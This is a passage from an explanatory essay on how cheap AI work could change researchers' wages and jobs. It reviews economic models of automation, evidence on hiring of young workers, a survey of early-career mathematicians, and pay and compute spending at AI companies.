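Restrepo proves that total wages in the model are never lower than they were before AI. The proof uses a hypothetical zone without AI. Suppose 1,000 people, with the same mix of skills as the whole workforce, earned $60 million a year before AI. If AI had pushed their combined wages down to $50 million, they could move to the zone, work as people did before, and produce $60 million again. The rest of the economy would lose only $50 million, because in a competitive market wages equal what workers add to output.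 Total output would rise by $10 million. But competitive markets already produce as much as possible, so the group's combined wages can't have fallen below $60 million.

The proof applies to workers as a group, not to any particular profession. The people in the zone have to include farmers, nurses and builders as well as researchers, because mathematicians on their own could still prove theorems but would have nobody to grow their food. Mathematicians' wages could therefore fall without contradicting the result.

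The starting point also matters, because the proof compares the future with an economy that has no compute. In *Discussion*, a commentary on the chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) point out that today's economy is already partly automated, and that it is unclear whether workers would gain from moving from there to full automation. They cite research by David Autor and Thompson which found that wages have historically fallen when automation mostly took over workers' most expert tasks. That precedent is worrying for researchers, who are paid mostly for expert tasks.

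### Sudden and gradual losses

A researcher's wages can fall abruptly or slowly, depending on what holds AI back. Suppose statisticians clean data, run analyses and design trials, and AI needs two units of compute to match an hour of their trial design. If a unit rents for $50 in the long run, statisticians will then earn $100 an hour.

If algorithms are what holds AI back, compute is plentiful but nobody yet knows how to make AI design trials. Only statisticians can design them, so they might earn $300 an hour. As soon as AI can design them too, the statisticians' wage drops to $100, because they have no other task to move to. The other $200 was rent from scarcity. Losing the last task that requires a skill always lowers the wage, but losing an earlier one may not. When AI took over data cleaning, for example, more statisticians would have competed to design trials, which lowers wages, but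 cheaper data might also have made more trials worthwhile, which raises them.

If compute is the constraint, AI can already design trials, but other users have bid the rent for a unit of compute up to $400. Matching an hour of a statistician's work on trial design takes two units, or $800, so laboratories keep their statisticians at $300 an hour. As compute gets cheaper, AI takes over the easiest tasks first, and wages dip while statisticians move to the remaining ones. When a unit costs $160, AI costs $320 per hour of trial design. If statisticians also earn $320 by then, laboratories begin to use both, and the wage then falls with the price of compute until it reaches $100. The statisticians end up with the same wage as in the earlier case, but they have had years to save or retrain.

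In the model, total wages rise steadily when compute is the limit, assuming that more of one kind of work makes other kinds more valuable. When algorithms are the limit, total wages can jump up or down.

AI's ability has limited its use in some research, and scarce compute seems to have limited it in other research. GPT-6 Astra was hundreds of times cheaper than a specialist when it solved the physics calculations, which suggests that the obstacle had been ability rather than the cost of compute. A physicist who did only such calculations would have good reason to fear a sudden loss of wages. Compute looked more like the obstacle for the open Erdős conjectures, since AI could solve a few of them but only at considerable expense.

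Scarce compute might also affect researchers before other workers. Restrepo thinks science and other important uses could take up so much compute that AI spreads only slowly through the rest of the economy. Researchers would then compete with machines early but could still find jobs elsewhere. Their pay would depend on whether other employers value their skills.

### Skills that AI can't match

All of this depends on AI being able to match every human skill. Thompson and colleagues doubt that compute could replace athletes, since people watch sport for human effort and achievement. They add that this may make little difference to growth. Output can keep growing if AI can do enough of the other work. A few irreplaceable people therefore wouldn't prevent most income from going to compute.

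Coordination could be a more useful skill. In *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), people can earn more than an AI that far exceeds them in every field, if they are much better at coordinating a team. One simulation has ten productive people and one coordinator. The productive people score 6 in each of two fields and 0.2 in coordination, while the coordinator scores 1 in each field and 0.9 in coordination. As AI's competence in both fields rises from 4 to 12 and its coordination stays at 0.2, the productive people are no longer employed. The coordinator moves to a team of AI systems and still earns more than other employers would pay.

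Even so, both groups' wages fall in this simulation, which also assumes that AI never gets better at coordination. That is a strong assumption, because AI systems already work in teams.

### Land, energy and equipment

The zone without AI would need land for its farms and houses. If AI companies bid up the price of land and energy, people in the zone couldn't work as they did before, and Restrepo's proof would fail. Restrepo acknowledges this but expects AI to help expand the supply of both. Even if it didn't, total income from wages, land and other scarce resources would still rise, but wages alone could fall, leaving a researcher who owns no land worse off.

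In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025), written for Epoch AI, Matthew Barnett expects the scarcity of resources such as land to push wages down eventually. He uses a standard formula in which output depends on labour, capital and a fixed amount of land, and he counts AI systems that can replace people as labour. If the exponents are 0.6 for labour, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land, a thousandfold increase in both labour and capital halves wages, because each worker has less land to work with. If AI systems multiply a thousandfold while capital such as factories, laboratories and railways stays the same, wages fall by 94%.

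Better technology can make up for this, and Barnett thinks it may well do so for many years. But progress has physical limits. If productivity grew just 1% a year for 30,000 years, output per worker would multiply by about 10^129, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, even with comparative advantage, wages would approach the cost of keeping an AI system running, which could be less than a person needs for food.

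In January 2025, Barnett put the chance of wages falling below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. These are informed guesses, not results of the formula. Barnett adds that people with such wages could still live well on dividends, welfare payments or charity.

The economist Philip Trammell is less certain that wages would fall. In *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, Trammell notes that natural resources now receive only a small share of income, so their scarcity should be a weak force for the time being. The effect of full automation then depends on how output responds when people and machines both double, and on how perfectly machines replace people:

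| Output | Machines replace people well but imperfectly | Machines replace people perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| Less than doubles | Unclear | Wages fall |
| Doubles | Wages rise | Unclear |
| More than doubles | Wages rise | Wages rise |

The labour share falls sharply in almost all of these models, but Trammell argues that cheap robots needn't lower everybody's wages. In Trammell's view, the many people who think they must are generalising from the one occupation that robots take over. If robots expand a single occupation, its output loses value, but this needn't happen if every occupation expands together. Researchers are a single occupation, so their wages may fall even if wages in general don't.

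According to Trammell, economists are wrong to assume that more capital must help workers whenever doubling all the inputs doubles output. Investors can put money into equipment for people or into machines that work alone. Suppose a university can afford either a chemistry laboratory for human staff or a data centre. If the data centre becomes far more productive, the university will fund that, and the chemists will have less equipment. In Trammell's formula, if capital earns a third of the income where people and equipment work together, a fourfold rise in the productivity of machines that work alone halves wages. Wages rise if the equipment that people use improves as quickly as the machines that replace them.

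Smith worries most about energy, because people need it as much as AI does. If more energy were all it took to make more compute, AI's owners could bid up the price of energy until ordinary people couldn't afford fuel or food. Smith thinks chips are harder to make than that, since the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, but still wants some legal limit on the land and energy that data centres use. Such a limit would also raise the ceiling on wages by keeping compute expensive.

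### If compute stops growing

Restrepo treats the growth of compute as given, but Thompson and colleagues doubt that it will continue at past rates. General-purpose processors improved by 52% a year between 1994 and 2003 but only 4% a year between 2015 and 2018. The graphics chips that run most AI have kept improving for longer, but they face the same physical limits. If computing stops getting cheaper, companies can expand compute only by spending proportionally more.

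If compute stopped growing at 900 units in the earlier table, the labour share would stay at 10% instead of tending to zero. Well before compute reached that level, many tasks could still be too expensive to automate. Thompson and colleagues cite a 2024 study of computer vision, which estimated that it would remain worthwhile for employers to pay people for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. High automation costs would do little to protect wages for research tasks that machines already do far more cheaply than people.

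Better algorithms can also make up for a shortage of chips. Between 2014 and 2023, they improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in training compute would have, while more efficient hardware contributed a factor of only 45. These figures are for training, whereas wages depend on the compute needed to run a finished model. But the figures still show that a shortage of compute doesn't guarantee a high ceiling on wages.

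### Who sets the price

Restrepo also assumes that competition makes employers pay workers what they add to output. If only a few universities hire specialists in a field, they may be able to pay less than that, and a specialist's actual wage may then be well below the ceiling.

A company that controls the best AI can charge more than its computing costs. If it charged ten times those costs, the ceiling on the report writer's pay would be $4 instead of $0.40. Higher prices would help people who compete with AI for jobs, but the same company could also make other things they buy more expensive. Thompson and colleagues also worry that if AI's owners become rich enough to gain political power and shape the rules, workers might not receive even what they add to output. Restrepo mentions a universal income and public ownership of compute as possible ways to share the gains.

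### Higher wages with a smaller share

Researchers can earn more while their share of the budget falls, and the same is true of workers in the whole economy, where the average wage is

wage = labour share × output per hour

Automation can raise wages even when it cuts workers' share of output. If people produce $100 an hour and receive 60% of it, they earn $60. If automation raises output to $200 and cuts their share to 40%, they earn $80. In the United States, the labour share fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019. *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) estimates that the falling labour share raised wages, accounting for about 16% of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. Most of the rest came from better technology and more capital per worker.

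Autor and Kausik prove that, with constant returns and competitive markets, the labour share that gives the highest wage depends only on the amount of capital per worker. They estimate that the labour share is above this level in all twelve rich countries they studied. For the United States, they find that cutting the share by 1% (from 60% to 59.4%, for example) would raise wages by 2.4%, which would require output per hour to rise by about 3.4%.

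The direction of the effect is plausible, but the size is doubtful. The equation behind the estimate explains less than a quarter of the variation in the American data. The formula also uses the logarithm of capital per hour in dollars, so a different unit would give a different effect. All the data come from before 2022, so they describe earlier kinds of automation. Autor and Kausik say that a falling share would lower wages if it were caused by market power rather than better technology.

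An older result needs less data. Caselli and Manning (2019), in *Robot arithmetic*, show that new technology raises the average wage if investment goods, such as machines, get cheaper relative to consumer goods and markets stay as competitive as before. At least some workers must then gain, though others may lose. All workers could gain if everybody could change occupation freely, but a mathematician with fifteen years of specialised training can't do that easily.

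Whether AI lowers the average wage, labour's share of income, or both depends on how easily it replaces labour. Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, models an economy in which AI is a separate kind of capital. The labour share falls when the elasticity of substitution between labour and AI is above 1, but the average wage falls only when it is above about 3. Between those values, AI raises the average wage but reduces labour's share of income. Daley's examples for research, with elasticities of 1.5 and 2, are both in this range.

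Yango considers an elasticity above 3 implausible because standard estimates are much lower. But those estimates describe whole economies, where most jobs include tasks that machines do badly. In jobs that consist of physics calculations or routine proofs, AI is already close to a perfect substitute. The average wage could therefore rise, for the reasons Yango gives, while the people who used to do those jobs earn less.

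## Which researchers gain and which lose

Cheap AI can end one researcher's job and raise another's pay, just as a program that transcribes interviews replaces an assistant's typing but helps the sociologist who conducts the interviews. Most researchers fall between these two cases, and how they fare depends on which of their tasks AI takes over and whether they use it or compete with it.

### Losing the easy or the hard part of a job

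Computers took over many of the tasks of both accounting clerks and inventory clerks in the United States, with opposite results. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) attribute the difference to the tasks that remained. Accounting clerks lost simple bookkeeping and kept the problems that require training, while inventory clerks lost their more skilled tasks, such as computing prices, and kept counting, weighing and stocking.

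| | Jobs, 1980 | Jobs, 2018 | Real hourly pay, 1980 | Real hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

In Autor and Thompson's model, people can enter an occupation only if they can do the hardest task it still requires. If a machine takes over the hardest task, more people qualify, so pay falls and employment rises. If it takes over the easy tasks, those who remain spend their time on work that few others can do, so pay rises and employment falls. The same pattern holds across 303 American occupations. Thompson gives the example of taxi drivers in an article by MIT Sloan. Their knowledge of local streets lost its value when satellite navigation arrived, and there are now many more drivers, on lower pay.

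The same tool can therefore have opposite effects on two people in one laboratory, because programming is the hardest task for many research assistants but a side task for the professor. For a pure mathematician, the hardest task is usually proving theorems. If AI proves the theorems and people are left to explain the proofs and teach, many more people could do the job, and it would probably pay less.

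It is doubtful that there would also be more such jobs. The model assumes that buyers want much more of an occupation's output when it gets cheaper, and that people still have to do the remaining tasks. Autor and Thompson also find that occupations shrink when they lose tasks overall, however hard those tasks were. Inventory clerks still had shelves to stock, but it is less clear who would pay for many more explanations of theorems.

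### Routine workers and geniuses

In *Genius on Demand*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) ask what would happen if AI could do the most creative part of intellectual labour. They distinguish between routine workers, who extrapolate from what is already known, and geniuses, who work out a new answer each time. For example, a hospital resident who applies a standard diagnosis is a routine worker, and a specialist who diagnoses a very unusual case is a genius.

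The model places questions on a line with one known answer in the middle. If d is a question's distance from the known answer, the value of an answer is:

routine worker: 1 − d ÷ q, or nothing if d is greater than q

human genius: 1 − η × d²

AI genius: 1 − η_AI × d²

Here q is how much uncertainty the person using the answer can tolerate. Beyond that distance, a routine worker's guess is too unreliable to act on. A genius always gets the answer right, but the effort rises with distance, at a rate of η for humans and η_AI for machines. The model assumes that η_AI is at least as high as η. With q = 0.25, η = 1 and η_AI = 3, the values are:

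| Distance from the known answer | Routine worker | Human genius | AI genius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Before AI, geniuses are scarce, so a manager assigns them to the questions where they add most. In this example, those questions are at a distance of 0.25, the point at which routine workers become useless. A genius adds 0.94 there, compared with 0.39 at a distance of 0.1, where a routine worker would have done fairly well. Many of the more distant questions go unanswered.

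Then an unlimited supply of AI geniuses arrives. In the short run, managers leave routine workers where they are, because contracts and habits take time to change. AI answers the questions nobody had time for and takes over the easier part of the human geniuses' work. The human geniuses move to more distant questions, where their advantage over AI is larger.

In the long run, once managers have reassigned everybody, AI replaces all the routine workers if η_AI is no more than 1 ÷ q². This is a much weaker condition than the one suggested in the paper's summary, that AI becomes nearly as efficient as human geniuses. With q = 0.25, the limit is 16, so distant questions could be 16 times as costly for AI as for a human genius and AI would still replace every routine worker, because it only has to be better than the routine workers. If η_AI were 20, routine workers would keep the questions between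 0.2 and 0.25, which are the hardest ones they can answer.

The human geniuses keep their jobs but don't necessarily gain. Although the model contains no wages, a genius could earn less if pay followed what each person adds. One who added 0.94 before AI would add at most 0.50 afterwards, because AI could have answered even the most distant question with a value of 0.25. Nobody in the model benefits as a worker from AI, because it only competes with people. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb acknowledge that AI's most promising use may be as a tool for people, which they leave to future research.

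### Working for experts or competing with them

AI can both compete with people and work for them in a model by Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*. Less knowledgeable people attempt problems and pass on the ones they can't solve to an expert. The more their workers can solve alone, the more workers an expert can support:

team size = 1 ÷ (h × (1 − z))

Here z is the share of problems that a worker, whether a person or an AI system, can solve, and h is the time an expert needs for each request for help, as a fraction of the time it takes to attempt a problem. If h is 0.5 and z is 0.85, an expert can support about 13 workers.

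Ide and Talamàs call AI "basic" if it knows as much as someone who was a worker before AI, and "advanced" if it knows as much as someone who was an expert. They illustrate the model with a basic AI that can solve 42.5% of problems and an advanced one that can solve 85%. With h at 0.5, knowledge spread evenly across the population and each solved problem worth 1, their formulas give these wages:

| Problems a person can solve alone | Wage before AI | With basic AI | With advanced AI |
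|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| 42.5% | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| 85% | 1.00 | 1.48 | 0.85 |
| All | 1.58 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The best experts gain from both basic and advanced AI, because it does their routine attempts at low cost. Anyone whose knowledge AI exactly matches loses, because an employer can rent the same knowledge for the price of compute. The least knowledgeable people lose from basic AI, because the best experts stop helping them and supervise AI instead, but gain from advanced AI, because they can ask it for help.

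Researchers in the middle may gain first and lose later. Someone who can solve 85% of problems earns 48% more when AI is basic, but 15% less than at the start once AI has caught up. A researcher whose pay has risen because of AI can't assume that better AI will raise it further.

Pay also depends on whether AI can work alone. If advanced AI could only give advice, the least knowledgeable people would earn 0.85 instead of 0.43, because AI would help them without competing for their work. Several experiments have found that AI helps the weakest workers most, but Ide and Talamàs point out that these experiments tested AI that gives advice. The systems that now solve research problems in mathematics and physics can work alone, so the experiments are a poor guide to what will happen to junior researchers.

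The experts' gains depend on strong assumptions. There must be more problems worth attempting than people and AI together can handle. If compute outgrows the supply of problems, everyone who knows less than AI becomes unemployed. If AI can solve every problem, even the best experts lose. The model also ranks all knowledge on a single scale, so an expert can solve everything that a less knowledgeable person can. *The Turing Valley* (2024) drops this assumption and lets AI be better in one area and people in another. Together they can solve problems that neither could solve alone, which gives people a role even if AI knows more in most areas.

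### How large research teams would be

These two models describe how work is divided, but a laboratory also has to decide how much work to take on. *AI and the Research Team* (Fourie, 2026) models a laboratory with one leader, whose judgement is in fixed supply, and team members who carry out the projects. As AI takes over a growing share of the members' tasks, each project needs fewer people but also becomes cheaper, so the laboratory takes on more projects.

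Let s be the share of tasks that AI does, r its price relative to a person's, and β the weight of execution, as opposed to the leader's judgement, in the laboratory's output. Compared with the start, the number of team members is:

(1 − s) ÷ (1 − (1 − r) × s)^(1 ÷ (1 − β))

The second column below gives the formula's results for β = 0.6 and AI at a tenth of the human price. The third shows how much more the laboratory would have to spend on execution, and the last shows what would happen to the team if that spending stayed fixed.

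| Tasks that AI does | Team members | Spending on execution | Team members if spending is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 2.2 | 2.5 | 0.91 |
| 80% | 4.8 | 6.8 | 0.71 |
| 93% | 6.5 | 15 | 0.43 |
| 99% | 2.5 | 28 | 0.09 |
| 100% | 0 | 32 | 0 |

In this model, team size grows until AI does about 93% of the tasks, then collapses. A laboratory that followed this pattern could keep hiring for years while AI took over most of its work, so growing teams are poor evidence that junior jobs are safe.

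The team grows only if the laboratory's spending rises. At the peak, the laboratory spends 15 times as much on execution as at the start, which may be realistic for a company that sells its discoveries but hardly for a mathematics department with a fixed grant. If spending is fixed, the team shrinks from the beginning. The model also holds wages constant, so it predicts the size of the team but not its members' pay.

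The collapse at the end depends on AI being able to do every task. If 10% of the tasks always need a person, the team never shrinks and ends up about 6.4 times its original size. If 5% do, it peaks at 6.5 times its original size and then settles at 6.2. The team eventually shrinks from its peak only if the share of tasks that need a person is below about 7.4%.

To find fields near the lower end, Fourie scored 3,600 abstracts from thirty fields by how much physical work the research involved. Algebra and theoretical computer science scored zero, and organic chemistry scored above 0.9. These scores are only a rough guide, because people may also be needed for reasons other than physical work.

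So far, Fourie has found no effect of AI on team size in a study of 2,279 lead researchers and 36,186 preprints up to December 2025. If the model is right, teams in less physical research should grow faster at first. The estimate of 0.19 (standard error 0.26) has the wrong sign, but it is statistically indistinguishable from zero and too imprecise to rule out a fairly large effect in either direction. Provisional data to June 2026 show no effect either. Fourie attributes this to researchers having hardly begun to use AI agents. In a survey in early 2026, only 20% of quantitative social scientists regularly used agents for coding, and most of the increase in use had come since late December 2025.

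Fourie predicts that teams with no irreducibly human tasks will peak in early 2027 if laboratories adopt AI as soon as it is capable enough. Allowing for delays in adoption and publication moves the median to mid-2028, with a 90% interval from mid-2027 to the second half of 2029. Fourie derives these dates from a trend in the length of software tasks that AI can complete, assuming that research tasks follow the same trend and that nearly all laboratories will eventually use AI for nearly everything it can do. If adoption instead levels off between 80% and 100%, the peak occurs in only half of Fourie's simulations.

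In 2030, Fourie plans to test the forecast by checking the number of authors per paper in algebra and theoretical computer science up to the end of 2029. If AI has by then taken over enough of the work and the number has not peaked, at least one of the forecast's assumptions is wrong. However, a laboratory could also grow by writing more papers with the same number of authors on each, and fellowships could keep people in jobs that should disappear under the model.

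### Researchers who use AI

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) provides the largest body of evidence on scientists' careers. The study, which *Nature* published in 2026, covers 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. The researchers trained a language model to identify papers that used AI and checked a sample of its decisions against experts' judgements. The model classified 0.75% of the papers as using AI.

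Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received 4.84 times as many citations. Newcomers who used it could expect to lead a project after 7.3 years, compared with 8.7 years for other newcomers. But teams that used AI had fewer newcomers, an average of 1.99 compared with 2.89 on other teams. The difference in established scientists was much smaller, with 3.58 on teams that used AI and 4.01 on the others.

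A newcomer who uses AI may therefore do better than one who doesn't, even though AI leaves fewer places for newcomers. The career figures include only people who got onto a paper, so they leave out those whom no team hired.

The study doesn't prove that AI caused any of these differences. Ambitious scientists and well-funded laboratories may be more likely to use it. The advantage in papers and citations remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. Most of the period the study covers was before large language models, when using AI typically meant training a program to find patterns in data. That took rare skills, whereas anyone can now ask a chatbot. Fourie cites an unpublished 2026 study by Hosseinioun and colleagues in which scientists who used AI had larger teams, so the evidence on team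 size is mixed.

In 2025, MIT disavowed a 2024 paper on who gains from AI in research, stating that it had no confidence in the data. The paper, by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at MIT, reported that an AI tool nearly doubled the output of the best materials scientists at a large company and did little for the weakest third. People still cite this result, but it is not evidence of which researchers gain.

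### Young workers and new hires

The best data on young workers cover the whole American economy. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records for millions of workers up to June 2026. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of the same age group in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and there was no sign of widespread job losses.

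According to a summary by Business Data Solutions (2026), an earlier version of the study, with data to July 2025, found that employers had mostly adjusted by employing fewer young people rather than paying them less. Goolsbee's work on government research funding would suggest the opposite for scientists, whose pay responds more than their numbers. This may be because employers can easily hire fewer beginners but find it hard to replace a specialist who already has a job.

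The fall in entry-level hiring may have other causes, such as interest rates, which rose sharply in 2022, just before companies began to use AI widely. Higher rates usually reduce hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* that interest rates affect employment in general but don't explain well why entry-level hiring fell so much more in occupations exposed to AI. SIEPR, an economic research institute at Stanford, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the United States and Britain.

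By contrast, *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor Market Effects of AI?* (Audoly, Guerin and Topa, 2026) found little indication that AI had reduced the number of advertised jobs. The two results may not conflict, because a fall in jobs for beginners could be hard to see in advertisements for a whole occupation. The payroll study is therefore better suited to showing who loses. But its best-known examples are software developers and customer service staff, so it supports a prediction about junior researchers more than it measures what has happened to them.

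There seem to be no good figures on the hiring of research assistants. The closest substitute is the job market for new economists, which has become much worse. In a survey by the American Economic Association (2025), economics departments reported hiring an average of 0.81 assistant professors each in 2023–24 and 0.69 in 2024–25, and they expected to hire 0.52 in 2025–26. Advertisements for full-time academic jobs in the United States fell by a third in a year, according to figures from the economist John List in Marginal Revolution's *Economics job market update* (2025).

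Most of this shouldn't be blamed on AI. Advertisements for federal government economists fell by 71% over the same year, which List attributes to spending cuts and a government shutdown. Universities that expect to lose federal grants also have reason to hire fewer people. Any effect AI has had can't be separated from these other causes using these figures.

None of these sources shows that AI has changed what researchers earn. Some striking evidence on pay comes from AI companies, but they compete for a small group of people with unusual skills.

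### What young mathematicians expect

There are no data on pay, so the next best evidence is what researchers expect to happen. For *Early career researcher responses to AI in math*, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs from nearly 60 institutions between 17 September and 8 October 2026. Of those who answered the question, 69.9% said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months. Almost all replied before 6 October, when OpenAI released solutions to more than 700 open problems.

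The survey spread through colleagues, mailing lists and group chats, so worried people may have been more likely to fill it in. Brandenberger and colleagues call it an informal temperature check rather than rigorous research. Respondents who said they were less likely to stay have not necessarily decided to leave. But if some do, the supply of mathematicians could shrink before funders cut any posts.

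One respondent said a university can buy a professor $2,000 worth of tokens or pay $40,000 a year for a postdoc. The respondent didn't think the two were equally good, but didn't trust administrators to see the difference. Someone else thought it just as plausible that universities would need more mathematicians to keep up with AI.

Several others described a problem that none of the economic models include. Mathematicians get jobs by publishing theorems, but a theorem is now weaker evidence of its author's ability. One respondent asked how a hiring committee would recognise talent if AI could reproduce a candidate's papers. Professors who proved themselves before AI don't face this problem, so AI would favour mathematicians with established reputations even if it made young and old equally productive.

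AI also makes some research strategies riskier. One student had given up on at least two projects because AI might solve the problem after the student had spent months on it. Another reported that partial results had become impossible to publish, since somebody could quickly solve the whole problem. Losing two months hurts a postdoc with a two-year contract much more than a tenured professor.

Access to AI costs money too. Among respondents who answered a question about subscriptions, 62% paid at least part of the cost themselves, and 20% had help from an adviser or research group. One feared a struggle between those who can afford the most powerful models and those who can't. A student who pays for AI is in effect taking a pay cut, though at current prices the cost of access is probably a smaller problem than the loss of jobs.

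Established mathematicians tend to sound more cheerful. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, Baker (2026) calls AI "a fantastic tool" for someone at Baker's career stage, and has used it to prove theorems, write software and prepare teaching notes. But age doesn't fully explain the difference. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* is based on interviews with more than 20 mathematicians, from incoming graduate students to prominent professors. Many of them were optimistic about their own work in the near future.

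Some people hope that mathematicians will make a living by explaining what AI has proved. One respondent to the survey suspected that this idea comes mainly from people with tenure, and found it hard to imagine anyone funding such work on a large scale.

### If junior work disappears

Junior researchers learn by doing work that somebody needs done. One of the surveyed mathematicians got a first paper because an older student needed simple but tedious calculations to generalize an earlier result. AI could probably do those calculations today, but the mathematician learned a great deal from them and gained a mentor for the rest of the doctorate.

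Suppose a doctoral student costs a laboratory $50,000 a year and does data analysis that would otherwise cost the same amount, so the laboratory trains a scientist at no extra cost. If AI can do the analysis for $2,000 a year, employing the student costs the laboratory an extra $48,000 a year, or $240,000 over five years. The laboratory may never get that money back, because the student can take a job elsewhere after graduating. Laboratories would therefore prefer that others pay to train the scientists they all want.

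Students could bear more of the cost of their training by accepting lower stipends, as apprentices once did, though this would exclude those without savings or rich parents. Governments could also fund training openly rather than through research grants. The sums would be large, because students make up about two fifths of the people paid from research awards at the universities in the IRIS records.

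AI may also make researchers' training faster. Some respondents said they understood papers sooner because they could get an answer without waiting for their adviser, and one found AI at least as helpful as an adviser. Others thought it was making them worse mathematicians. One had begun asking AI to explain difficult arguments step by step, and each time found it harder to go back to working them out alone. The survey can't show which experience is more common, or whether those who feel they are learning faster really are.

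In Hao and colleagues' data, new researchers take seven to nine years to lead a project. At that rate, a laboratory that stops hiring them in 2026 would not run short of leaders until the mid-2030s. Fourie warns that automation could in this way erode the judgement the whole laboratory depends on. The remaining leaders would then be scarce and could earn a large rent, so today's established researchers might gain first from cheap assistance and later from a lack of successors.

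This would happen only if AI still couldn't do the leaders' work by then. If it could, the missing generation would mean few lost results, and those who had left research early might have chosen well. A 24-year-old deciding whether to start a doctorate and the agency that would fund it both have to guess which is more likely.

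## Pay in AI research, where machines already do much of the work

AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and does a growing share of their research. If cheap machine work eliminates researchers' jobs or lowers their pay, that should happen early at these companies. So far, they have hired more people and paid some of them very large sums.

### Offers, averages and shares

In 2025 Meta offered the 24-year-old AI researcher Matt Deitke an estimated $250 million over four years, including up to $100 million in the first year. Deitke had turned down $125 million before meeting Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, according to Asianet Newsable, which cites the *New York Times*. The head of Vercept, the start-up Deitke was leaving, wrote that the rumours about pay were true, GeekWire reports. Fortune (2025) put Meta's highest reported offers at $300 million over four years.

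Very few people get such offers. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* counts at least 16 scientists and engineers who joined Meta from rivals. Ten came from OpenAI, and none of those ten had an offer of $300 million. Much of the pay is in shares that typically depend on performance and may take more than four years for the employee to own. Anyone who leaves early can lose the shares they don't yet own.

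*AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site 爱范儿, describes a study of about 42,000 AI researchers in the United States. In the study, the annual income of the best-paid 1% in companies rose from $595,000 to $1.94 million, while that of the best-paid 1% in universities rose from $301,000 to only $392,000. Deitke's offer comes to about 32 times the $1.94 million per year.

Average pay is also high at Anthropic, which spent over $1.7 billion on staff in the third quarter of 2026, or $107,000 per employee per month, according to Kabir (2026) in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*. That average covers all 5,300 employees, not just researchers, and $1.1 billion of the total was paid in shares, according to 杨 (2026) in *Anthropic 人力成本曝光*.

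Anthropic employees' equity is worth far more than their annual pay. At $83 a share, the price Anthropic set for its stock market listing in November 2026, employees' options and stock units covered shares worth $232.5 billion. That is about $43.9 million per employee, before subtracting what they must pay to exercise their options, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026). Fore's *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million* (2026) reports that at least 400 early hires will be worth $100 million or more.

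Most of this wealth comes from owning shares. Anthropic's valuation rose from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $1.5 trillion in 2026, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile for investors. Shares worth $500,000 at the earlier valuation would have grown to about $12 million, or somewhat less because the company issued new shares. The employee received the $500,000 for working and the rest for owning part of a company that sells AI, a gain that a postdoc who only uses AI doesn't get.

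### From universities to companies

Four leading AI companies employ at least 80 current or former professors, according to a rough count in *The Atlantic* that 爱范儿 cites. In the study of 42,000 researchers, those under 40 were about six times as likely to leave a university as their older colleagues. About 70% of those who moved were still at a company five years later.

The companies also recruit outside computer science. Between May and July 2026, Google and Anthropic hired three prominent economics professors who study AI's effect on jobs, as Tiku (2026) reports in *Why tech companies are poaching top economists*. In July, Jacob Tsimerman won the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, and minutes later announced that he was joining OpenAI's safety division.

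Tsimerman's move to OpenAI is weak evidence of the market price of theorems. Nichols (2026), in *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize*, attributes the move to concern about AI safety. Cohen (2026), in *The Math Superstar Who's Terrified of AI*, reports that Tsimerman is on leave from the University of Toronto and wants to use mathematical methods to evaluate AI and understand its decisions. OpenAI is therefore paying him to work on AI, not to produce the proofs that its models can now produce cheaply.

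AI companies attract many professors with compute as well as money. Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said it would be very hard to give up a company's resources and return to working with poorly equipped graduate students. 张 reports in *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头* that Gonzalez thinks most colleagues who take leave to join AI companies will stay there.

### Spending on compute and on people

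Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, nearly six times as much as on staff. Staff's share of spending on the two fell from about 26% in the first half of the year to 15% in the third quarter. Part of the drop may be temporary, because the third quarter included $5 billion of unusually expensive short-term compute.

Much of this compute is used to answer customers' requests, so it counts as production, not research. Anthropic spent $9.74 billion on R&D in the first half of 2026, according to R&D World. Its whole staff cost about $3.1 billion in those six months. Even if every employee had worked only on R&D, staff costs would have been about 32% of R&D spending, compared with about 62% in American business R&D as a whole.

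Epoch AI has separated the two uses of compute for three companies, two of them Chinese. Research compute here includes training new models.

| Company and period | Research compute | Compute for customers | Staff | Staff share of staff and research compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1bn | $2.7bn | up to $2.9bn | up to 41% |
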